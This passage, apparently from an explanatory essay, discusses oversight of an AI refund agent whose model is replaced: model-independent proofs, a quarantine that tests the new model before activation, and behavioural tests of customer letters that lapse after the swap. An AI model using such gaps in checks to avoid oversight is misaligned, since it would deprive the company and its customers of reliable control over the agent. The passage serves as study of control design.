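If the company had instead proved that the old model would approve only valid refunds, that proof would not apply to the replacement. The proof in the table still holds because it doesn't depend on the model. The company had to decide on this kind of proof when it designed the refund program, before the agent changed anything.

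Zhu and Wang's quarantine would let the old model keep working while a program outside the agent tested the new one. The ledger would activate the new model only after it had passed. Routine tests might delay activation by a few hours, but the delay might be much longer if people first had to find out what the new model could do.

The letters to customers are still the hardest part to check. The company can limit whom the agent writes to and block messages that contain passwords, but it has no exact specification of honest advice and no world model that predicts how each customer will act on it. It therefore relies on the behavioural tests to check the advice, and those tests stopped being valid at two in the morning.
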